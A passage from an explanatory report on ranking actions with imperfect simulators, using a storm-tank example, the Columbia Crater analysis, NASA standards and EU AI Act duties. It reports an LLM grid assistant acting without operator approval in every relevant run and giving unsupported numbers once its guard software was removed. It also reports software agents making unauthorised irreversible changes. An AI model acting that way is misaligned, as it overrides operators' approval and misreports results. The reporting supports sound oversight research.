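To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving simulators, Vista and Epona, on 400 short clips:

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
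| L0: distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L1: carries out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| L2: time before the average path error exceeds 1.8 metres | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

A team that chose a simulator by appearance would pick Vista, whose video is slightly more realistic, even though Epona follows the driver's commands much better. The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of a US traffic lane, so the last row shows how long the simulated car stays in its lane on average.

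This partial trial compared the simulated path with the command, not with a real car's motion, so it doesn't establish that either simulator meets L2. Neither simulator had to detect or refuse an unfamiliar case. Two simulators are too few to show how often realism and responsiveness diverge. Oefinger and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order.

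The contents of L2 carry over easily to simpler stand-ins. For the pumping station, a declared range might read as follows:

1. States: storms of up to 30 mm, with the tank between 10 and 80 cm full at the start.
2. Actions: delayed, partial and immediate pumping. The diversion is outside the range.
3. Horizon: 25 minutes. The predicted level drifts by up to 1 cm in each five-minute step, and the engineers accept an error of 5 cm.
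4. Quantities compared: tank level and electricity cost. Nobody has compared anything in the culvert.
5. Results: regret and false clearance risk for each action, with the number of real trials and their dates.
6. Boundary check: a program that compares each request with items 1 to 3 before the stand-in returns a score.

A 60 mm storm would fail the boundary check, and so would the diversion in any weather. The check requires only a record that nobody has tested the stand-in on the diversion, not an estimate of how likely the culvert is to collapse.

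## Planning cautiously with a stand-in

The pumping station's stand-in mispredicts peak levels by several centimetres, even within its validated range. Engineers can allow for such errors by changing how the ranker chooses. The rules below cover different errors, and the diversion still ranks first under most of them.

### Margins on limits

The simplest rule tightens the limit, so that an action passes only if

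predicted peak + margin ≤ 100 cm

A margin of 10 cm is two standard deviations of the scatter. It rules out delayed pumping (99 cm) and barely keeps partial pumping (90 cm). The margin covers missing randomness and moderate parameter error if someone has estimated their size. The diversion, with a predicted peak of 70 cm, passes any margin up to 30 cm.

The best width depends on what the margin costs. Suppose again that the station can delay its pumps by any number of minutes, and that each centimetre of predicted peak it gives up costs 0.2 in savings. With a margin of m centimetres, the average value is

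10.2 − 0.2m − 50 · P(Z > m/5)

where Z is a standard normal variable.

| Margin | Saving | Average overflow penalty | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10.2 | 25.0 | −14.8 |
| 5 cm | 9.2 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 cm | 8.2 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 12.2 cm | 7.8 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 20 cm | 6.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

The value is highest with a margin of 12.2 cm, where one more centimetre reduces savings by as much as it reduces overflow losses. A margin 8 cm too wide lowers the value by 1.2, while one 7 cm too narrow lowers it by 6.1, so it is better to err on the wide side.

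A wider safety margin can reduce both violations and reward. Younger tested a planner that drives a simulated robot to a series of goals without touching hazards. The planner uses a model learned from old records and replans at every step. Its plans must keep a set distance from every hazard and use up at most 5% of the remaining distance to that boundary in one step. As the required distance grew from zero to half a metre, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 57% to 7%. The average reward peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at half a metre.

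On a more crowded course, violations fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% with half a metre. The planner had to move at every step, but on 26% of steps with the half-metre margin, it could find no nearby plan that kept the full distance. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes, but the rise is large.

### Varying the parameters

If engineers don't know how worn the pumps are, they can simulate every action with a range of pump capacities. Suppose they try eleven values from 80% to 100% of the rated capacity, and the predicted peak for delayed pumping rises evenly from 99 cm at full capacity to 107 cm at the lowest. Delayed pumping then overflows the tank in nine of the eleven runs. This method addresses parameter error but takes eleven runs per action instead of one. It does not address structural error, because every run uses the same equations.

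Roboticists call the method domain randomisation and use it to train controllers. The range affects how well the controllers perform. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking robot and found a typical error in forward speed of 0.20 metres per second with a tuned range, 0.27 with a wide one and 0.35 with a narrow one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a controller trained on very different robots may favour movements that are safe on all of them, and so move too cautiously on the real one. It advises measuring the important parameters first and varying only what remains uncertain.

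Training on varied conditions sometimes helps with problems outside the training range. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools despite typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions. The model also got better at recovering from timeouts and other run-time errors, which the training had left out. It closed about 27% of the accuracy gap that these errors caused in a model trained on clean examples. The varied training did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean tasks, which was 0.643, compared with 0.638 for the other model.

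Zhou and colleagues suggest that their model benefited by learning a general tendency to retry. A ranker can't benefit in the same way because it only reads the simulator's output, and the culvert survives in all eleven runs.

### Penalising disagreement between models

When the records don't determine a single model, developers can fit several and distrust the predictions on which they differ. The usual rule is

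penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, and u measures how much the models disagree. Shrinkage can pull a score up or down towards the prior mean, whereas this penalty only ever lowers it.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made the idea popular. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO as subtracting a penalty of this kind, and MOReL as building a pessimistic version of the simulator that discourages plans that leave the known region. Both address uncertainty caused by limited data.

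Suppose the station's engineers fit three models and take each action's score from the middle one, less half the spread between the highest and lowest predicted peaks:

| Action | Original score | Peaks in the three models | Score after the penalty | Worst score in any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delay pumping | 10 | 95, 99, 106 cm | 4.5 | −40 |
| B: pump partly | 8 | 87, 90, 93 cm | 5.0 | 8 |
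| C: pump now | 5 | 79, 80, 81 cm | 4.0 | 5 |
| D: divert through an old culvert | 11 | 69, 70, 71 cm | 10.0 | 11 |

The penalty correctly ranks partial pumping above delayed pumping. The diversion still ranks first because all three models omit the culvert, so their forecasts for the diversion agree. *WOMBET* (2026) uses such a penalty while replanning. Its guarantee that the real return won't fall below the penalised forecast assumes that the models' disagreement is at least as large as their true error, which isn't true here.

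Learned models may disagree about a rarely used action only because they have few records of it. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) tested a rule that subtracts 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate. With the least data, the rule cut the share of choices that went to a poorly covered fourth action from 49% to 23%.

With the error variances assumed earlier for the station, 12 for the diversion's saving and 1 for the others, the same rule gives the diversion 11 − 0.75 × 3.46 = 8.4 and partial pumping 7.25, so the diversion still ranks first. Raising the factor from 0.75 to above about 1.2 would put partial pumping ahead, but only because the diversion's saving is uncertain. If engineers measured the saving precisely, the penalty would shrink even though the culvert would be as weak as before.

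Penalties of this kind were still standard in 2026. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they reduce overestimation but need careful tuning and can restrict later exploration. It therefore trains several policies that differ in how cautious they are and chooses among them in each state. MOPO itself has fallen behind the best newer conservative method, averaging 70.3 against 83.6 on twelve simulated running and hopping tasks in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025). An expert scores about 100 on this scale.

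Disagreement can also show developers where to repair a model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing people pairs of simulated events and asking which is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which event is better for the task might prefer a robot that reaches its goal by passing through a wall. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an event, training adjusts the model to fit

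P(people prefer event 1 to event 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

The program mostly asks about states where several copies of the model make different predictions. In simulated mazes of four sizes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 84–88% to 94–97%. Asking about randomly chosen states raised it to 90–93%.

A program that knew the true rules supplied all the answers, so we don't know how well the method works with human judgement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. At the station, the method would produce few questions about the diversion because the models agree, and the simulated events would show only a tank.

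### Planning for the worst model

Instead of subtracting a penalty, a planner can choose the action whose worst result is best:

choose the action a that maximises min over models m of score(a, m)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces this approach to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The approach needs a set of models that includes one close enough to the truth, but it doesn't need probabilities. For the station, the table's last column ranks the actions D, B, C, A. Delayed pumping drops to last because one of the three models predicts an overflow.

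The result depends heavily on which models engineers include. If they add a fourth model in which the culvert collapses, the diversion's worst score becomes 11 − 50 = −39 and partial pumping comes first. But if they also add a model of a freak storm in which partial pumping overflows the tank and immediate pumping doesn't, immediate pumping comes first, even if such a storm happens once in a thousand years. A softer version averages over the worst few models instead of using only the worst. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), such methods' caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

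### Acting one step at a time

Replanning after every step corrects errors in the predicted state before they build up, and lets a planner work within a short safe horizon. The planner still needs a margin. Without one, Younger's planner had a violation in more than half of its episodes on the simpler course, even though it replanned. Replanning takes 0.4 to 0.7 seconds of computing time per step for ten-step plans, and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds for plans of twenty or thirty steps.

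A planner can prepare different continuations for different observations, such as "start the pumps if the level passes 85 cm". *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves that this helps only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes its best continuation. In one of the paper's tests, lamps show the agent which door is locked. At the station, the rising water provides such an observation before an overflow. The culvert has no sensor, so replanning every five minutes wouldn't reveal a crack. A camera in the culvert might help if cracks appear well before a collapse.

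### Rechecking the leading actions

A ranker can use its stand-in to make a shortlist and a more faithful model to rerank it. This corrects any error that the better model doesn't share, and limits the slow calculations to a few actions. But the shortlist has to be long enough. If it contained only the station's top two actions, the diversion and delayed pumping, even a perfect model could do no better than the diversion, worth 1.0. With three actions on the list, it would find partial pumping, worth 6.9.

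The better model also has to include the missing hazard, because a more detailed model of the tank alone would leave the diversion's score at 11.

### Reversible actions

Another rule penalises irreversible actions, which limits the damage from any kind of error. The diversion scores 3 higher than partial pumping, so once a margin has removed delayed pumping, any penalty above 3 ranks partial pumping first. The rule works only if someone recognises that the diversion is irreversible, which requires realising that the culvert could break. It also discourages irreversible actions when they are the right choice.

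Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built this distinction into a ranker for software agents. At each turn, a small model chooses among asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. It scores each by

predicted success − λ · predicted cost − η · predicted risk of a critical error

A critical error is an irreversible change made without the required authorisation. To train the model, Liu and colleagues copied the software environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted kind of step in its own copy, and let the agent finish each task. This gave 3,115 outcomes, including those of steps the agent would not have taken.

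Critical errors occurred in 3.7% of the runs that began with an irreversible step, 3.4% of those that began with a reversible step and 4.3% of those that began with a question. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because irreversible steps were possible at only some decision points. Still, the figures suggest that a reversible first step often postpones the mistake rather than preventing it.

### Declining to recommend

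A ranker can also return no recommendation. This makes sense when the leading actions are too close to separate, when no action passes the safety test, or when the case lies outside the validated range.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) treats two actions as too close to rank if their scores differ by less than 2ε, where ε is the most that each score may be wrong. Errors of ε in opposite directions could reverse a gap that small. With ε = 1, the diversion (11) and delayed pumping (10) are too close to rank. Kim and colleagues then run more simulations of the close actions, or collect real data if the records cover those actions poorly. Repeated runs of a deterministic stand-in give the same scores, so collecting real data is the remaining option.

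In Younger's results, with margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of violations came after a plan that had failed the planner's own safety test inside the model. But a violation followed soon after only about 3% of the failing plans, so a planner that stopped whenever a plan failed would usually stop unnecessarily. Younger suggests treating these failures as warnings to switch to a fallback controller, which the tested planner lacked.

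The effect of declining depends on that fallback. If the station's fallback is to pump now, each refusal loses 1.9 when the recommendation would have been partial pumping and gains 4.0 when it would have been the diversion.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, the ranker stops intervening after it proposes the same kind of step three times in a row, and the original agent finishes the task alone. Without this rule, the ranker overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered its benchmark score by 0.071. With the rule, it intervened at 23% of them and raised the score by 0.034. One likely reason is that the training outcomes came from a single forced step followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so they don't cover repeated overrides.

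On 89 new task families, the average gain ranged from 0.022 to 0.058 across three agent sizes, although the gains for the two smaller agents could be due to the choice of tasks. Critical errors increased in every evaluation that reported them. Liu and colleagues therefore call this a result about competence, not safety. Stepping back returned control to the agent rather than to a person.

### Catching the culvert

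Barring the diversion isn't enough by itself. The table gives the top-ranked action and its realised value under two rules:

| | Diversion allowed | Diversion barred |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | Diversion, 1.0 | Delayed pumping, −11.0 |
| Margin of 10 cm | Diversion, 1.0 | Partial pumping, 6.9 |

Without a margin, barring the diversion makes the outcome worse, because delayed pumping takes its place. The station needs a rule for each error.

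One way to notice the diversion's risk is to keep a list of hazards outside the simulator, with a rough probability and loss for each, and subtract the expected losses from the scores. Even if the estimated probability of the culvert collapsing were half the real rate, the diversion would rank below partial pumping. The list takes little effort to keep, but it includes only hazards that somebody has thought of.

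Nuclear engineers have long made such lists, and researchers connected with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have combined one with a simulator. *First-of-a-Kind Risk-Informed Digital Twin for Operational Decision Making* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first estimates how likely each control option is to keep the plant away from automatic shutdown, and updates these estimates as the plant's condition changes. A deterministic simulation then checks the options, and the program combines both assessments to choose one, which it either carries out or reports to the operator. *Risk-Informed Decision-Making and Reconfiguration using OPRA* describes a tool of the same design whose probabilities depend on the health of individual components. In a design like this, an old culvert on the list of components would count against the diversion even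 if the simulation contained only a tank.

Engineers can also bar actions outside the validated range. Kim and colleagues have a graded version of this rule. For a chosen action a and an alternative b, it computes

certificate = (predicted score of a − predicted score of b) − ε · D

where ε is the model's typical error on the records. D is large when either action is rare in them. In a single state where the operators chose a with frequency p and b with frequency q, D works out as √(1/p + 1/q). The rule trusts a if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every well-covered alternative.

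Suppose that in 200 similar storms, the station's operators pumped partly 120 times, pumped at once 76 times, delayed pumping twice, and used the diversion twice. With ε = 1, the certificate for the diversion against partial pumping is 3 − √(1/0.01 + 1/0.6) = −7.1, so the rule rejects the diversion. For partial pumping against immediate pumping, the certificate is 3 − √(1/0.6 + 1/0.38) = 0.9, so the rule accepts partial pumping. In tests with a simulated arm pushing objects on a table, the decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that failed.

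A small trial can show whether a barred action deserves its ban. Kim and colleagues direct trials to the actions with the fewest records, and the number of missing records is

n · [1/(K · M) − share of the records]

for n records, K actions and a chosen limit M on how rare an action may be. With n = 200, K = 4 and M = 5, each action needs 5% of the records, so the diversion is eight short. Eight diversions would expose a culvert that fails one time in five with a probability of 83%, but probably by collapsing it. An inspection, or a trial with a repair crew present, would be a better start.

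*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) proposes testing planners that search through long plans on about 50 problems. Researchers carry out the best plan found at each stage of the search and count how often an earlier plan works but the final one fails. In all 82 such cases that allowed a comparison, the failing plan had the higher model score.

The last safeguard checks the prediction after the action has started. *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes NAMAC, an adviser for an experimental nuclear reactor. When one coolant pump loses power, NAMAC simulates a few hundred ways of speeding up the other, ranks them by fuel temperature, reactor power and strain on the pump, and recommends the best. If the operator accepts, NAMAC later compares the predicted temperature and power with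 the observed values. If either prediction is off by more than 10% of the normal value, NAMAC orders a shutdown.

In a worked example, the differences stayed below 1%. They exceeded the limit in three of 46 further tests with different pump failures, all three with a complete and rapid loss of the pump. However, the "reactor" was the same physics simulator that had produced NAMAC's training data. The tests therefore show that the check can detect errors in the learned model, but not how it handles a mistake in the physics simulator itself.

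After a collapse, a similar check at the station would detect if the water did not fall as predicted. The ranker could then start the pumps in time to prevent a flood, but too late to save the culvert.

### What caution costs

The main objection to all these rules is that they discard good actions along with bad ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic planner avoids whatever the data covers poorly, even if its true value is high.

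Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a planner plays the first machine forever. Without the penalty, their agent briefly tries the second and then settles on the better one, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

They also measured the cost on simulated robots by adding a penalty to a method designed to work without one:

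| Size of the penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 12 tasks | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Average score, 9 tasks with narrower data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

Small penalties lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and the largest lowered them by about 22. Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which probably exaggerates the loss. The best method designed to be cautious scored 83.6 and 73.3 on the two sets of tasks, higher than their method on both. Some tasks also needed the penalty, which raised the score on one hopping task from 54 to 106.

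The evidence therefore counts against heavy penalties more than against caution itself. The benefit of a penalty also depends on the amount of data. In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, the penalty improved the result by 0.053 with the smallest data set and by 0.004 with the largest. As data accumulates, the models' predictions differ less, so the penalty shrinks and the planner becomes less cautious under the same rule.

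Average scores also leave out one reason for caution, which is that some mistakes can't be undone. A simulated robot that falls over starts again in the next episode, and a slot machine costs little to try, but an agent that experimented as freely with the station's culvert could destroy it.

Testing a doubtful action can recover much of the benefit lost by avoiding it. Kim and colleagues combined new data with other corrections and reduced regret by 10% to 25% compared with the best pessimistic rule. For the station, suppose the engineers think the culvert is equally likely to be sound and never collapse, or to be weak and collapse one time in five. The diversion is then worth (11 + 1)/2 = 6 on average, less than the 6.9 from partial pumping, so they are right to bar it. If they could learn the culvert's condition from an inspection, they would use the diversion when the culvert was sound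 and partial pumping when it was weak, for an average of (11 + 6.9)/2 = 8.95. The gain over always using partial pumping is about 2 per storm, or about 100 over 50 storms, so the inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

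## What operators need to be told

An operator at the pumping station has to approve the ranker's recommendation, whatever rules the ranker follows. The screen shows the diversion in first place, with a saving of 11 and a predicted peak of 70 cm. The operator cannot tell from these numbers that the stand-in omits the culvert, or that nobody has compared its predictions for the diversion with results. The engineers who built the stand-in know both facts. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers knew similar things about a simple damage model, but little of that knowledge reached the managers who could have acted on it.

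### Columbia and the Crater formula

On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the damage while the crew was in orbit.

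The cameras had given no clear view of the impact, so the engineers turned to Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

In Crater, a deterministic stand-in, p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the tile. V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density.

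The formula began in 1966 as an equation for damage by micrometeoroids, and engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They checked it by firing projectiles at single tiles. They used no projectile larger than 3 cubic inches, because they didn't believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

| Quantity | Validated limits | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
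| Density, pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed, feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter, inches | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume, cubic inches | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The first three rows are within the limits, so someone who checked only those could have approved the analysis. But the foam's volume was 400 times that of the largest test projectile. If the debris's shape, density and speed and V\* stay the same, the formula makes depth proportional to diameter. Increasing the diameter from 2 inches to 6 therefore triples the predicted depth, but no test had shown whether real damage grows that way.

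Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles, so they regarded it as conservative. It also ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, which they assumed would stop the foam. Both observations about Crater were correct, but the engineers knew the direction of its error only for small projectiles and had no evidence that the dense layer could stop something so large.

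The foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, not tile. The engineers had a similar formula for that material, calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the only scenario with a leading-edge strike had an angle of 21 degrees. But foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that it would not penetrate. Some were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody did further analysis. According to the investigators' findings, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the foam critically damaged the leading edge, and NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate.

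Both formulas had predicted possible penetration, so the engineers were not misled by a reassuring simulation. Nobody had validated their models for such debris, and they interpreted the results in line with a long-standing belief that foam could not harm the leading edge.

### How the caveats disappeared

The engineers presented their analysis to the manager of the engineering support room at 7 a.m. on 24 January. An hour later, he summarised it for the Mission Management Team, which was responsible for decisions about the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces what happened to the caveats:

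| Stage | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 40 minutes | Nobody knows where the foam hit, and it is hundreds of times larger than Crater's test projectiles |
| Spoken summary to the managers, about three minutes | "A lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but nothing about Crater's limits |
| Chair's closing summary | No burn-through expected, so the damage is a matter for repair after landing |
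| Official minutes | No mention of the foam strike |

The managers heard that the analysis was uncertain, but not that its main tool had no test data for debris of this size. That lack of data was a reason to doubt the conclusion itself.

Even in the full briefing, this fact was easy to miss. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, the engineers' estimate at the time, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, found "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to a 640-fold difference in size. He suggested a title stating that the test data showed two models to be irrelevant.

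A better slide might not have changed the outcome. Managers had said that the strike posed no safety issue before any analysis began. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, and the managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought the requirement should have been to prove that the shuttle was safe. It also found that the engineers should have given a range of uncertainty, using tools they already had, and that the managers should have demanded one.

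### What NASA now requires

NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations partly in response to the accident and issued an interim version in 2006. The current revision, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. NASA (2026) approved a handbook for applying it in February 2026.

Analysts who use a model outside its validated range must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect on the results. For Crater, the warning could have read: "The diameter is 6 inches, and the limit is 2. The volume is 1,200 cubic inches, and the largest tested was 3. The effect on predicted depth is unknown."

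A report to a decision maker must also include:

1. Warnings about unmet acceptance criteria, broken assumptions, exceeded limits, error messages and known defects, with at least a rough description of how each affects the results.
2. The uncertainty in the results, as a number or in words, or a clear statement that no estimate is available.
3. The method behind any estimate of uncertainty.
4. Ratings of the model and of this particular use of it, with any shortfall from the levels the project set in advance.
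5. The findings of technical reviews.
6. The qualifications of the people who built the model and of those who ran it.

The last item would have been informative in 2003. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing site.

A deterministic stand-in returns "70 cm" with no indication of error, and analysts often don't add one. The second item requires them to give an error range or state that there isn't one. Several of the warnings in the first item are also required when evidence is missing, so analysts can't treat a check that nobody made as one the model passed.

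The standard has gaps that matter for action rankers. It requires analysts to report the ratings in item 4 but sets no minimum rating. Projects can adapt the requirements with approval, and NASA only recommends recording important physical processes that the uncertainty analysis left out. For example, a model of a storm tank might omit flow through a culvert. An analyst could give a careful error range for the water level, based on hundreds of storms, without mentioning the culvert.

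### When a warning helps

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. An operator may follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the software raised no alert. Warning operators can reduce this reliance, but it can also lead them to reject good advice.

How much an operator can learn from a warning depends on how often it appears with good recommendations. Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations are bad, and compare three kinds of warning:

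| Warning | Appears with bad recommendations | Appears with good recommendations | Chance that a recommendation with this warning is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |
| Broad warning | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 17% |
| Specific warning | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% |

The general disclaimer doesn't help the operator judge a particular recommendation, because it appears every time. An operator who investigates every broad warning finds nothing wrong in five cases out of six, and so has reason to take the next one less seriously. Investigating the specific warnings turns up a real problem half the time. Only 1 of the 82 recommendations without a specific warning is bad, so the absence of one is also informative.

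A general disclaimer may still make operators more sceptical of everything. At the station, this helps when an operator rejects the diversion in favour of partial pumping, which gains 5.9 on average. It does harm when an operator rejects partial pumping in favour of pumping now, which loses 1.9. Suppose that a share s of the recommendations are for the diversion, the rest are for partial pumping, and the disclaimer increases the rejection rate equally for both. The disclaimer then helps only if

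5.9 · s > 1.9 · (1 − s)

This requires s to be above 0.24. If the ranker recommends the diversion less than about a quarter of the time, operators would do better without the disclaimer, even though it is true.

These calculations assume particular responses, so the station would have to test how its own operators respond. Engineers could show operators past storms, attach the notice to a random half of the recommendations, and record which recommendations the operators accept. The test needs both good and bad recommendations, because a notice that lowers acceptance of both equally has not helped operators tell them apart. The engineers would need about 90 independent decisions with the notice and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 50% at the 5% significance level. Repeated decisions by the same few operators would count for less. The engineers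 should also repeat the test after some weeks of use, since operators may read the notice carefully at first and later ignore it.

### Alarms and approvals in grid control rooms

Software for grid control rooms can alert operators or request their approval. The 2021 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition for programs that control simulated grids, tested the first approach. An agent had to raise an alarm before it failed, and its alarms drew on a limited budget of operator attention. Without that limit, an agent could raise an alarm at every step and never miss a failure, but its alarms would be as uninformative as the general disclaimer.

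An agent can raise this kind of alarm only if it recognises that it is in trouble. An agent relying on the pumping station's stand-in would have no reason to raise one for the diversion, because the stand-in predicts a peak 30 cm below the limit. A separate check against the validated range, which doesn't depend on the stand-in's forecast, could raise the alarm instead.

The assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built for transmission operators, who run high-voltage grids, uses the second approach. An operator types a request in ordinary language, and a language model chooses which analysis tools to run on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. Conventional software between the model and the tools enforces four rules:

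1. The model can run only tools on an approved list.
2. Each request has a maximum number of steps.
3. No action that changes the system, sends a notification or starts an outside process goes ahead without the operator's approval.
4. Every number in an answer comes directly from the tools' results, with its unit, variable and time.

Each approval can be used only once, for one user, in one session, and for one tool with particular settings, so an operator who approves one action has not approved a slightly different one.

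Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on 118 tasks, including twelve kinds of adversarial input. In 590 runs with the main language model, it chose the right tools 96.5% of the time and completed 93.7% of the tasks. They also ran every task three times with each of four language models, and the software enforced all four rules in all 1,416 runs. This implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 99.8%, although repeating the same tasks gives less evidence about untested kinds of request. When they removed the software, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required approval, and the tools' results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. The checks take 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, which is too short a delay to justify omitting them.

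These results describe the software. When the paper appeared, nobody had measured how the assistant affects operators, such as whether they reject bad actions more often or approve whatever appears on the screen. The third rule ensures that an operator makes the decision, but an operator without the relevant facts may still decide badly.

The fourth rule guarantees where a number came from, but not that it is right. If the station used the same software, the screen would correctly show the stand-in's predicted peak of 70 cm for the diversion, with the unit and the time. Even if that prediction were accurate, the culvert could still collapse. The software could add a fourth label to each number, showing whether the action is inside the validated range.

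### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to supply instructions for use. A provider is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the information users need to interpret its output.

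Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stop the system, and interpret, disregard or override its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the text of both unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

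| Kind of system | Date of application |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The National Law Review notes that the Annex III uses include critical infrastructure. The rules for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Other systems already in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. A town that installed a ranker in 2026 and never redesigned it might have until August 2030 to comply.

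The pumping station's ranker may not count as high-risk. A program that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the ability to infer outputs from inputs. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but draining a storm tank may not count as supplying water. A grid operator's safety software is a clearer case of a high-risk system.

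The meaning of "safety component" also changed in 2026. The amendment excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, user assistance or convenience. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A provider would find it hard to defend describing an electricity-saving ranker as performance optimisation if a bad recommendation could flood a street.

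If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes. The European Union made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A builder of general planning software could use that exception to avoid disclosing its simulator's weaknesses.

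Organisations that provide or use AI systems must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. The amended duty does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

Much of the technical detail is still missing. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

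Even when Article 13 applies, the instructions it requires will describe the system as a whole. An operator with a few minutes to judge a diversion needs the facts about that diversion on the approval screen.

### A notice for the diversion

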